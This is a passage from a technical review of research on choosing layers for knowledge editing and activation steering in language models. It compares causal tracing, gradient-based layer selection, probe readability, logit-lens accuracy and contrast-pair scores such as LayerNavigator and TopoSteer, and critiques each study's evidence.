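After an edit, LLaDA could predict some four-token answers correctly when every token was masked. For 53 per cent of these answers, revealing one correct token made the model get at least one of the others wrong. Park and Jo then included partly revealed answers in the search, and success with four-token answers rose to 73 per cent in LLaDA and 80 per cent in Dream. They had not changed the edited layers, though someone who saw only the original failure might have blamed the choice of layer.

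### Tracing as a guide in newer models

Park and Jo also compared tracing and editing across layers. They edited a sliding window of four layers in each model, then ranked the windows by how often the edits succeeded and by tracing effect. In LLaDA the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still succeeded in later layers where the tracing effect had declined.

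A wide range of editable layers explains the low correlation in Dream better than unreliable tracing does. Unreliable tracing is unlikely because two other ways of locating facts, one based on gradients and one on deleting MLP outputs, each had a correlation of 0.98 with tracing in Dream. The correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares averages over many facts and so can't show that tracing identifies the best layer for each fact.

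The best window also differed between closely related models. It was layers 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5 7B but layers 4 to 7 in Dream, which its developers had initialized from Qwen2.5. Similarly, *Moir* (2026) reports that instruction tuning moved the tracing peak in Qwen3 from layer 8 to layer 14. *Moir* still uses tracing to choose the six adjacent layers it edits, but repeats the tracing for each version of a model.

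Rewording the prompt can move the peak even for a single fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the tracing peak was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for a third wording. These are only a few examples, but such shifts are a practical problem because an edit should work for all wordings.

The choice of layers to edit may also depend on the form of the knowledge. According to *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), tracing effects in GPT-J peak at layers 2 to 4 when a prompt states a rule as a formula or a description, and at layers 13 to 15 when it gives an instance of the rule. The paper's method therefore edits two separate groups of layers.

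Some studies find tracing useful. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers and word positions with stronger tracing effects. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits to traced layers of Gemma 3 succeeded 95.2 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 94.8 per cent for edits to the last three layers. The difference was larger on a finer-grained test of generalization, at 75.0 against 70.9 per cent. This suggests that tracing can find a good region of the model to edit, but not necessarily the right layer for a given fact.

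### One layer for every fact

Even if tracing can't identify the best layer for each fact, editing all facts at one fixed layer may work nearly as well. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested this by editing every fact at every layer of three models, using a variant of ROME and five datasets. They call a fixed layer "golden" if editing there works about as well as choosing the best layer for each fact in hindsight. Their main measure, rewrite accuracy, is the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicts correctly.

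A fixed layer usually came close. On CounterFact, the best fixed layer of Llama 2 7B reached 99.95 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the best layer for each fact. But the best fixed layer differed between datasets, even within this one model of 32 layers:

| Dataset | Best layer by overall score | Best layer by rewrite accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 3 | 4 |
| ZsRE | 7 | 10 |
| WikiRecent | 12 | 19 |
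| WikiCounterfact | 14 | 12 |
| WikiBio | 16 | 13 |

The overall score also includes side effects and, depending on the dataset, fluency and related questions. Many layers perform almost equally well, so these differences matter less than they seem to. When Datta and colleagues chose the layer using a different dataset, rewrite accuracy was only 1.8 percentage points lower on average than when they used a sample of the same dataset. They therefore describe golden layers as a property of the model more than of the data.

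Editing the last layer of GPT-2 XL caused the fewest side effects on all five datasets, leaving more than 99 per cent of unrelated predictions unchanged. Edits there cause little harm because they have little effect of any kind, so this result isn't a reason to edit the last layer.

### Choosing the layer from gradients

Editing every fact at every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues also propose Layer Gradient Analysis, which chooses a layer without trial edits. For each layer, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's weights, once for the old answer (g) and once for the new answer (g′). They sum g·g′ over a sample of facts, exclude layers with extreme values, and choose the layer with the highest total.

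A high product requires both gradients to be fairly large and to point in similar directions. To lower the loss on the new answer by a small amount ε, the weights must change by at least ε/‖g′‖. If G is the length of the largest old-answer gradient at any layer, then for a positive product this minimum is at most

εG / (g·g′)

A layer with a high product therefore needs only a small change. But this argument is about the smallest possible change to a layer's weights, while ROME's change also depends on the key and the value. The argument makes the method plausible but doesn't prove that the method finds the best layer.

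The results are better than those of tracing, though often only slightly. In GPT-2 XL, the method improved the overall score by an average of 1.9 per cent over tracing across several datasets and editing methods. Compared with randomly chosen layers, it improved the overall score on ZsRE by an average of 8.7 per cent across the three models. Layers chosen by tracing also beat random ones on ZsRE, by about 6 per cent, so tracing averaged over many facts provides some useful information.

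The differences were largest on WikiBio, where the edits insert longer statements. The table gives rewrite accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Traced layer | Gradient-based choice | Best fixed layer | Best layer for each fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68.9 | 74.8 | 82.6 | 89.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 88.2 | 95.6 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.2 | 81.2 | 85.4 | 93.0 |

Using gradients to choose the layer closed 43 to 76 per cent of the gap in score between the layer chosen by tracing and the best fixed layer. In GPT-2 XL and Gemma 3 12B, editing every fact at the best fixed layer still scored more than six points lower than editing each fact at its own best layer, so a single layer is not always enough.

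The method was also 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer. On WikiRecent, however, an older gradient method that uses only the new answer did better in GPT-2 XL, and tracing did very slightly better in Llama 2 7B.

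## Where a concept can be read and where it can be changed

Testing an intervention at every layer takes a lot of computation, so many researchers instead find the layer where the concept is easiest to read, usually by training a probe at each layer, and steer there. Kunda and colleagues chose the layer that best separated texts with and without the wanted style. Bigelow and colleagues chose theirs because linear probes for all the qualities they studied worked about as well there as at any other layer.

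The shortcut of steering at the most readable layer may not work best, because a steering vector is useful only if the downstream layers respond to it. Readability can still help, since if two kinds of text have clearly separate activations at a layer, the difference between their averages should make a cleaner steering vector.

### Why the two layers could differ

A probe can read information that later layers no longer use. For example, if only layers 13 to 18 use the sentiment of a film review, a probe at layer 25 may still be very accurate, but a vector added there is too late to affect the layers that use the sentiment.

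Probe accuracy also tends to level off across layers, so its peak is a poor guide to where to steer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measured three concepts in three models by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. From three eighths of the way through the model onward, the AUROC varied by at most 0.04 between layers. For sentiment in the LLaMA model, the best layer changed from 14 to 16 when the researchers chose the probe's direction on one set of texts and tested it on another, and the AUROC of the two layers differed by only 0.002. If the effect of steering varies a lot over the same range of layers, picking the layer with the highest AUROC is little better than picking one at random.

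The result also depends on how the concept is read. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a small nonlinear network recovered all the answers to geography questions, whereas the logit lens recovered only 28 per cent at its best layer.

Even at the right layer, a probe's weights may be a bad steering vector. If both classes have normally distributed activations with the same covariance matrix Σ, the most accurate linear probe has the weights

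w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class averages. Suppose the classes differ by 10 along one coordinate, where activations have a standard deviation of 10, and by 1 along another, where it is 0.5. The weights are then 0.1 and 4. The probe relies almost entirely on the second coordinate because it is less noisy, although the activations differ much more along the first. The cosine similarity between the weights and the actual difference is only 0.12. A long vector along w would mostly push the second coordinate far outside its normal range.

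### A gap in three multimodal models

Wang and colleagues tested the shortcut in three models that accept text, sound and images. They collected 375 examples of five emotions in these three media and trained linear probes at every layer. They then steered one layer at a time, with the same method and dose as in their joy experiment. The table gives the best layers, with normalized depth in brackets, and the correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect across all layers.

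| Model | Layers | Best for probing | Best for steering | Distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 7 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 10 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 9 | 0.36 |

One paper concludes that probing and steering depend on different layers, and that the best layer for steering stays between 0.48 and 0.74 of the model's depth, while the best layer for probing can be almost anywhere.

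Before the experiment, they set two criteria, either of which would count as a gap: a correlation below 0.30, or a distance of at least five layers between the peaks. All three models met only the second. The correlations are moderate and positive, so layers with better probes also tended to be better for steering. The distance criterion is easy to meet. If noise alone determined both peaks in a 28-layer model, they would be at least five layers apart about 70 per cent of the time.

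The narrow band of steering peaks is based on three models, and three random depths would fall within a range this small about one time in six. It also depends on MiniCPM, where the evidence is weakest. When the researchers added joy vectors at layers 14, 18, 22 and 27 of MiniCPM together, the probability of joy rose by only 0.022 (confidence interval −0.064 to 0.122). The same method raised it by 0.55 in Qwen and 0.42 in Phi-4. If steering MiniCPM at four layers has no clear effect, the peak in its single-layer sweep may be mostly noise. Without MiniCPM, the steering peaks are further apart (0.48 and 0.74) than the probing peaks (0.81 and 1.00).

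Wang and colleagues also say that steering in the right zone is about 26 times as effective as steering at the best layer for probing. They compare a rise of 0.549, from vectors at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 of Qwen, with a rise of 0.021 from a vector at layer 27 alone. A vector at layer 18 alone gave a rise of 0.152, about seven times the rise at layer 27, though its interval just includes zero. Moving the single vector from layer 27 to layer 18 therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the difference between 0.021 and 0.549. The rest came from steering at four layers, which also adds more in total. Both ratios are unstable because the effect at layer 27 could be zero or as high as 0.128.

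The paper's probe accuracy is also unusual because the probes were trained on sounds or images and then used to classify the emotion of texts. It therefore measures how similarly a layer represents emotions across media. In Qwen, accuracy peaked at layer 27, where it was about 56 per cent, compared with 20 per cent by chance. A probe trained on text might have done best at another layer.

There is still good evidence that layer 27 is a bad place to steer joy in Qwen. The full sweep used 100 texts per layer for each emotion and dose, and the effects were near zero in the earliest and latest layers. The results for other emotions are less certain. At their best single layers, anger rose by 0.079 and sadness by 0.040. When GPT-5.5 judged texts steered at four layers, joy rose by 0.246, but anger and sadness rose by only about 0.02 each.

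### The stable-but-uncommitted explanation

To explain the gap, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to track the target emotion's word across Qwen's layers, with 30 prompts for each of three emotions. The word typically entered the top 50 predictions at layer 23. Its median rank was in the tens of thousands until layer 22, then jumped to first or second. Probe accuracy had reached 95 per cent of its maximum by layer 20, and they put the steering peak at layer 19.

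One proposal is that steering works best at layers where the representation of an emotion is stable but the next word is not yet determined. The representation is not fully formed in earlier layers, and by later layers the word is already determined, so an added vector can no longer change it.

The proposed order depends on differences of a single layer. The steering peak was at layer 18 with a dose of 8 per cent and at layer 20 with a dose of 12 per cent. A peak at layer 20 would coincide with the point where probe accuracy levels off. A peak at layer 18 would be five layers from the point of commitment, one more than the researchers had allowed for in advance. They had also predicted that commitment would come before probe accuracy levelled off, but found the opposite.

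Steering at late layers may be weak because few layers remain to process the vector, so it mostly promotes the words it points towards. This is simpler than the explanation that the model's output is already settled by then and a late vector can't change it. That explanation is also harder to accept, since the trained last-layer vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked mainly by changing the first word of the answer.

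Both explanations predict that steering gets weaker near the final layer, but they make different predictions for individual prompts. If commitment is the cause, steering should stop working at an earlier layer on prompts where the emotion word rises earlier, even though the number of remaining layers is the same. Wang and colleagues compare only typical layers across all prompts, so their results can't distinguish the two explanations.

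Their measurements suggest a better way to use probes in Qwen, which is to choose the earliest layer where accuracy is close to its maximum. This rule would have picked layer 20, which was also the best layer for steering at the higher dose. Choosing the layer with the highest accuracy may have failed in Qwen largely because accuracy hardly changes in the last quarter of the model. The earliest-layer rule would have failed in MiniCPM, where probe accuracy peaked nine layers before the steering effect did. MiniCPM was also the clear failure for Wang and colleagues' formula, which is based on readability and remaining depth.

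### Separation along the steering vector

A closely related shortcut worked well for Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*. They steered Gemma-2-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B, all instruction-tuned, towards five behaviours such as sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards. Instead of training a separate probe, they measured how well the steering vector itself separated the examples they had built it from. They projected each example's activation onto the vector and calculated

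d′ = |m₁ − m₀| / √(½(s₁² + s₀²))

where m₁ and m₀ are the average positions of the two classes along the vector, and s₁ and s₀ their standard deviations. If the averages are at −1 and 1 and both standard deviations are 0.65, d′ is about 3.1.

They then compared the layer with the highest d′ to the best layer found by testing every layer from 10 to 31 at five strengths. The table gives the median share of the best layer's improvement that the layer with the highest d′ achieved. For the last column, they instead tested the three layers with the highest d′ on separate examples and kept the best.

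| Type of answer and source of the vector | Highest d′ | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Written, average over the answer's tokens | 89% | 100% |
| Written, last token before the answer | 80% | 99% |
| Written, last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

The choice of token from which to take the vector mattered as much as any other factor. When the vector came from the last token of written answers, the layer with the highest d′ was often a poor choice for steering, and steering there sometimes had no effect.

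Choosing the layer with the highest d′ also failed in some cases that the medians don't show. On multiple-choice questions about hallucination, Llama showed the behaviour 36 per cent of the time without steering, 48 per cent with steering at that layer, and 80 per cent with steering at the best layer. Choosing a good layer is also easier because the restricted range excludes the first ten layers of every model and roughly the last quarter of Gemma's 42 layers. If most of the remaining layers work about equally well, even a random choice would recover much of the improvement.

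Still, d′ could be a better guide than the probes in the emotion study, for two reasons. It measures the vector that the researchers add, on the same kind of text that they steer. It also keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off. With normally distributed activations, a d′ of 4 corresponds to an accuracy of 97.7 per cent and a d′ of 6 to 99.9 per cent. For some behaviours, Hundia and colleagues found values between 5 and 10, where accuracy would hardly differ between layers.

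### Mixed results in diffusion and speech models

*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) studied discrete diffusion models, which, like LLaDA and Dream, refine a whole text over many steps. Two small models, MDLM and SEDD, gave opposite results. They have the same architecture, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and their developers trained them on the same data but with different loss functions.

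Zhou and colleagues steered three adjacent layers at a time towards positive or negative sentiment. In the table, the probe accuracy is the average over the three layers, and the swing is the difference in the share of positive texts between the lowest and highest steering strengths.

| Model | Steered layers | Probe accuracy | Swing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 5–7 | 83.3% | 74.2 |
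| MDLM | 7–9 | 84.4% | 70.3 |
| MDLM | 8–10 | 84.4% | 62.1 |
| MDLM | 9–11 | 84.3% | 59.8 |
| SEDD | 5–7 | 79.9% | 38.8 |
| SEDD | 8–10 | 82.1% | 90.8 |

In MDLM, steering worked best in the earliest group of layers, where the probes were least accurate. But probe accuracy differed by only about one percentage point across the groups, so it gave almost no basis for choosing between them. In SEDD, later layers were better for both probing and steering.

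Zhou and colleagues explain the MDLM result by the number of layers an early change still passes through. This can't be the whole explanation, because SEDD has as many layers and responded more than twice as strongly to later steering. They attribute the difference between the two models to the loss function, but they tested only one model per loss, so other differences between the training runs could also explain it.

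Results from a larger model, LLaDA, also count against their explanation. LLaDA has 32 layers and the same type of loss as MDLM, but steering worked best at layer 26, where probe accuracy was 98.0 per cent, compared with a maximum of 98.1 per cent at layer 23. Zhou and colleagues describe LLaDA as a mild case of the gap because its strongest individual sentiment features were at layer 14, but there was hardly any gap by probe accuracy, the measure researchers usually rely on.

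In speech recognition, how closely probe accuracy tracked the benefit of steering depended on the model and the attribute. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) trained probes to detect speakers' sex, age and accent in three systems with 24 layers each. They then steered the activations of groups with more transcription errors towards those of groups with fewer. For sex in Whisper, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.004, and the probe worked best at layer 9 while steering worked best at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for the probe and 12 for steering.

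These experiments measure transcription errors, which may have little to do with a model's representation of sex or age, so they don't directly test whether that representation is easier to change at some layers. The effects were also small. In reruns of 22 selected settings, no group's error rate fell by more than 0.7 percentage points. A ranking of layers by such small differences could easily change with another set of recordings.

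### Moving a probe without changing behaviour

Researchers sometimes check a steering vector by applying a probe to the activations at the next layer. This can be very misleading, because the effect may have disappeared by the last layer. In the speech model Wav2Vec2, Bourrel and colleagues steered the layer 4 activations for recordings of male speakers along the direction of a sex probe. This raised the share of recordings that the probe at the next layer classified as female from 8 to 99.87 per cent. At the last layer, the share was 41 per cent with steering and 40 per cent without it. Steering also slightly increased transcription errors.

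Later layers had evidently undone that shift. Even a lasting shift doesn't guarantee a benefit. In Whisper, a similar vector raised the share from 5 to 97 per cent at the last layer of the encoder, the part that processes the sound, but errors fell by only 0.24 percentage points.

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compares steering with patching on a question of grammar. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary should leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John should. Qwen3-0.6B Instruct correctly answered only 25 per cent of questions about sentences like the second, although a probe could recover the right answer 90 per cent of the time.

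The researchers steered this model at the layer where the probe was best, along both the probe's weights and the difference between class averages. At every strength they tried, steering changed none of the 18 wrong answers they wanted to correct and none of 14 right answers to questions of the first type. Patching in activations from another sentence did correct some answers. In the table, the gain is how much more often patches from correct donor sentences corrected an answer than patches from wrong ones.

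| Model | Best layer for probing | Best layer for patching | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 7 | 9 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 18 | 18–20 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruction-tuned | 16 | 26 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 17 | 27 | 0.19 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning moves the usable form of the information about ten layers later. The evidence for this is thin. The test contains only 24 sentences of the relevant type, in three languages. They also began each patching sweep at the layer where the probe was best, so they couldn't have found an earlier layer that worked better. The peak at layer 26 of Qwen3-0.6B is especially surprising because the patch changed three words in the sentence, and only one or two of the model's 28 layers remained to carry the change to the answer.

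Steering may have failed because the vector mainly represented a verb such as "promised", and adding such a vector needn't change the model's answer about who leaves. Lu and colleagues checked what the probes had learned by leaving out all sentences with a particular verb during training, then testing the probe on those sentences. In Qwen3-14B, the probe still worked, and its accuracy for the second type fell only from 95.8 to 94.4 per cent. In the six smaller models, including the one they steered, the probes relied heavily on recognizing the verb. Patching doesn't depend on finding the right direction, because a patch carries all the information at the chosen words.

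Steering worked best several layers before the probe's best layer in Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal, whereas patching worked best ten layers after it in the two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. If the patching results hold up, moving a fixed number of layers from the probe's best layer won't find the best place to intervene.

### Reading and steering during training

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examines when in training a concept becomes readable and when it becomes steerable. It covers six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training and on four kinds of task. At each point, Xun trained a probe to read the target property and then steered along the probe's weights at the same layer.

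By step 1,000, the earliest point tested, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. In the 12B model, the AUROC of the answer scores rose from 0.52, barely better than chance, at step 1,000 to 0.91 at the end of training. A nearly perfect probe in a model that can't yet do the task may be detecting particular words in the prompt rather than something the model has computed. Probing an untrained model would help test this.

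To measure steering, Xun compared the probe's direction with random directions of the same length:

z = (e − μ) / σ

Here e is the average change in the right answer's lead over the next-best token, in logits, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes caused by random vectors. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, z was between −2 and 2, so the probe's direction did no better than a random one. Xun found five combinations outside that range, where chance alone would produce about two. Four of the five were negative, all within the first 2,000 steps, so steering towards the answer made it less likely. The only positive one, in the 12B model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000. Two OLMo-2 models gave similar but weaker results.

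The steering dose was very small. The added vector had a length of 1, whereas the residual stream in the middle layers of Pythia-410M has a length of about 15 to 25, according to Vardhan and Teja. The dose was therefore about 4 to 7 per cent of the stream there, compared with 12 per cent in the joy experiment. The average effect never exceeded 0.016 logits, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 50.4 per cent. Xun argues that the dose was not the problem because stronger vectors had no greater effect. But the paper doesn't give the strengths of those vectors or the length of the stream, so we can't tell whether any of the vectors was large enough to change behaviour.

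But a small dose doesn't easily explain why the probe's direction did no better than random ones. As long as the model responds linearly, halving the dose halves e, μ and σ, so z stays the same. The test should also be quite sensitive. The 12B model's vectors have 5,120 entries, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.014 with the direction that most improves the answer. A probe direction with a similarity of 0.03 should give a z of about 2.

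Rounding could weaken this argument. At half precision, a common format for running large models, a logit between 8 and 16 can change only in steps of about 0.008, so small differences between directions might be lost. A larger dose might also produce an effect that the linear approximation misses. Unless one of these applies, the more likely explanation is that the probes' weights are poor steering vectors. Bigelow and colleagues found this in their own work, where vectors from average activations worked at a single layer but probe weights did not.

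Xun's results don't show whether the layer was also wrong, because the study tested steering only at the layer selected for probing. Repeating the test at that layer with the difference between class averages, and at other layers with both kinds of vector, would separate the effect of the vector from the effect of the layer.

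## Attempts to predict the effective layer

If researchers understood why steering works at some layers and fails at others, they could pick a good layer before steering anything, so prediction is a test of the explanations proposed so far. The test is demanding only if the researcher fixes the rule for choosing a layer in advance and the rule does better than steering somewhere in the middle of the model. In weight editing, a gradient-based method that used no trial edits chose better layers than causal tracing did, though often only slightly better, and the results for steering are weaker.

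### The two-factor formula

Wang and colleagues turned their explanation of the emotion experiments into a formula. Steering should work at a layer if the emotion is readable there and enough layers remain to act on the added vector:

effect(l) ∝ max(0, p(l) − θ) × max(0, L − l − τ)

Here p(l) is the accuracy of the probe at layer l, and L is the number of the last layer. The threshold θ is the lowest useful accuracy, and the threshold τ is the smallest useful number of remaining layers.

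Suppose that the last layer is 27, θ is 0.54 and τ is 0. If the probe's accuracy is 0.53 at layer 19, the predicted effect there is zero. If it is 0.555 at layer 20, the prediction is 0.015 × 7, or 0.105. An accuracy of 0.56 at layer 24 gives only 0.02 × 3, or 0.06, and the last layer always gets zero. These accuracies are made up, but the thresholds are the ones that Wang and colleagues chose for Qwen. They searched for the best pair of thresholds separately in each model:

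| Model | θ | τ | Predicted best layer | Measured best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.54 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.24 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 10 | 19 |

The results in the first two rows are less impressive than they look, because each uses two adjustable numbers to match a single number. Setting the thresholds also required the measured steering curve, so the layer was not predicted in advance.

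The formula can never predict a steering peak later than the layer where the probe is most accurate, whatever the thresholds, because neither factor can be higher in later layers than it is there. This limit explains both the successes and the failure. In Qwen and Phi-4, the probes were most accurate at layers 27 and 25, so the formula could predict a peak at most of each model's layers. In MiniCPM, the probe was most accurate at layer 10, so the formula could not predict the steering peak at layer 19.

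The thresholds also differ too much to describe a common mechanism. In Phi-4, a layer needs more than 14 layers after it to have any predicted effect, and layer 16 is the last that qualifies. The same requirement would rule out every layer from 13 onwards in Qwen and put the predicted peak at least eight layers too early.

Even in Qwen, the formula fits only the position of the peak. The probe's accuracy reached a maximum of about 0.56 and came within 5 per cent of that only at layer 20. With θ at 0.54, the formula predicts no effect at any layer before layer 20, yet steering had its largest effect at layer 18 for joy and layer 17 for anger.

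Wang and colleagues suggest that a third factor matters in MiniCPM, where steering may not take effect before a certain layer even if the emotion is already readable. They leave open how to measure this limit independently, and without that measurement researchers would have to infer it from the steering peak it is supposed to predict. MiniCPM's measured peak may also be mostly noise, so the formula's failure to predict it is not strong evidence against the formula.

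### Readability in the model's own output format

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* replaces the probe with the logit lens. For each layer, it calculates how often the lens ranks the right answer first among all tokens. This needs no training or fitted thresholds.

The paper tests the idea on questions with one-token answers, such as completing "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". For each kind of question, one answer is the target, and the effect of steering is how much more likely the target becomes when a steering vector for it is added to prompts with other answers. Across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation between lens accuracy and this effect was between 0.72 and 0.87 for five kinds of question.

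Both quantities rise with depth, which alone would produce a good part of the correlation between them. After controlling for layer number, the correlation across all five kinds of question was 0.51. For geography it was 0.37 and no longer statistically significant.

In Gemma-2-2B, the lens did not recover the right answer at any layer before layer 16, and its accuracy peaked between layers 23 and 25. A steering vector for "Paris" likewise redirected completions at layer 22 but had no effect at the middle layer, even though many more layers come after the middle layer to act on the vector. In OLMo-2-1B, steering also failed at the middle layer but worked at layer 13.

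The paper also measured how strongly the final logits respond to tiny random changes at each layer. Steering generally worked worst at the most sensitive layers, with correlations between −0.73 and −0.99, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a strong downstream response helped steering. Depth could also explain this, and the response to random directions needn't match the response to a steering vector. The paper also added its vectors at their natural length, so those from late layers may have been longer.

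The direct term may explain why late layers can do well here. When the answer is a single token, a vector that points towards that token's row in the output matrix can change the answer without much further processing by later layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* gives essentially this explanation. It also reports that steering refusal, a behaviour that involves more than one word, works at the middle layer of Llama-3.2-1B. Lens accuracy may therefore be a good guide for steering answers but a poor one for steering the tone or attitude of a long text.

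### Scores computed from the contrast pairs

Several methods choose a layer by examining the differences between paired examples before averaging them into a steering vector. This takes little computation because the activations are already available.

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025) wanted to steer at several layers at once, but there are 4,960 ways to choose three layers out of 32, too many to test. Their method, LayerNavigator, scores each layer by adding its discriminability (D) and consistency (C), then picks the layers with the highest scores.

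D measures how well the steering vector separates the two classes. It is the variance between the class averages along the vector, divided by the total variance along it. For classes of equal size this works out as

D = d′² / (d′² + 4)

where d′ is the measure of separation that Hundia and colleagues used. If researchers compute both from the same activations, D and d′ rank layers in the same order. C measures agreement. It is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual differences, and it is low when the examples call for different directions.

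Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced another measure of agreement, prompt-boundary alignment, in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*. For each concept, they combined five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins. This gave 500 activation differences at every layer, and they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of these differences. If the differences have equal lengths, this average is close to C², so the two measures would rank layers almost identically when applied to the same activations.

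Robertson and colleagues compared alignment with a coarse steering sweep that tested every fifth layer at three strengths. Layers with high alignment were much more likely to allow strong steering, and the best layers varied between concepts. They then ran a search program that tried 50 combinations of layer and strength for each concept. Restricting the search to the 15 best-aligned layers reduced the number of trials needed to reach 95 per cent of the best result by 39.8 per cent on average.

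This is useful, but the gain is modest because 15 layers are about half of a typical 7-billion-parameter model. Any rule that excludes the first and last few layers would probably save some trials too. The measure also compares each search with its own best result, so a search that missed the best layer could still look fast. That is less of a concern here because the restricted search largely preserved the final quality.

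The third method, TopoSteer, comes from *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026). It treats each difference as a point and finds the shortest tree that connects all the points with straight lines between them. The tree's total length is the layer's score, and TopoSteer steers at the layers with the highest scores.

The score depends on how far the differences are spread around their average. It doesn't directly depend on the average itself, which is the steering vector, because moving every point by the same amount leaves the tree's length unchanged.

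### Opposite rankings from the same steering vector

A small made-up case shows how much these scores can disagree. Take four contrast pairs and activations with only two entries:

- At layer A, the differences are (5, 0), (3, 0), (4, 1) and (4, −1).
- At layer B, they are (7, 0), (1, 0), (4, 3) and (4, −3).

The average is (4, 0) at both layers, so a researcher would add the same vector at each. For D, we assume that each pair lies symmetrically around zero.

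| Score | Layer A | Layer B | Preferred layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNavigator: class separation (D) | 0.97 | 0.78 | A |
| LayerNavigator: agreement (C) | 0.99 | 0.90 | A |
| LayerNavigator: total | 1.96 | 1.68 | A |
| Alignment | 0.96 | 0.75 | A |
| TopoSteer: length of the tree | 4.2 | 12.7 | B |

LayerNavigator and TopoSteer normally standardize each entry of the activations first. In this example, that narrows the gaps but doesn't change the order.

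Nguyen and colleagues prove that this is a general pattern. If the class averages stay fixed and the spread around them grows, the tree gets longer while D falls. But the proof shows only that the two scores can disagree, not that steering works better at the layer with the longer tree. One could equally argue that it works worse there, since a single average represents widely spread differences poorly.

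Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. If the examples form two separate groups, the long connection between the groups raises the score, even though the average points between them and fits neither. They therefore report the share of the tree's length that comes from its longest connection.

TopoSteer may also work partly by avoiding early layers. Its test questions come in pairs that differ only in the last word, the answer "Yes" or "No". At the first layer, the activation at this word contains little besides the word itself, so the differences between paired activations form two tight clusters, and the tree is short. As later layers bring in information from the rest of the question, the clusters spread out and the score rises.

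### The comparison on persona questions

Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on six behaviours, including conscientiousness, self-awareness and a wish to build alliances. They built the vectors from about 700 pairs for each behaviour and tested them on 100 other questions, always at a strength of 1. The table gives the average probability of the wanted answer, in per cent, when steering at one layer. The second version of TopoSteer scales all differences to the same length before building the tree, so only their directions matter.

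| Model | Unsteered | Random layer | D only | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, directions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

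TopoSteer produced the largest gain in Llama 8B, at 5.8 points. Steering at a random layer from the middle third of the model gained 2.4 points, so about 40 per cent of TopoSteer's gain required only a rough idea of where to steer. TopoSteer beat this random baseline by 3.4 points and LayerNavigator beat it by 1.2.

The random-layer baseline is noisy because it uses only one layer for each behaviour. For alliance building in Llama 8B, the random layer reached 89.4 per cent, compared with 83.0 for TopoSteer and 81.7 for LayerNavigator, so both methods missed a much better layer in the middle of the model. An average over all the middle layers would be a better baseline.

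When three layers were steered in Llama 8B, the choice of layers mattered even less. Randomly chosen layers reached 85.8 per cent, compared with 85.9 for TopoSteer and 86.4 for LayerNavigator. The stronger combined steering may make up for a poor choice of layers.

In Qwen2.5 7B, all the methods scored within a point of the unsteered model and of one another, which is too close to rank them. Layers still matter in this model, and there were better choices than those based on the contrast-pair scores. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a method that measures the effect of every layer on 200 labelled questions and then learns to choose layers for each input. Averaged over one, two and three steered layers, it reached 89.0 per cent in this model, compared with 85.9 for TopoSteer.

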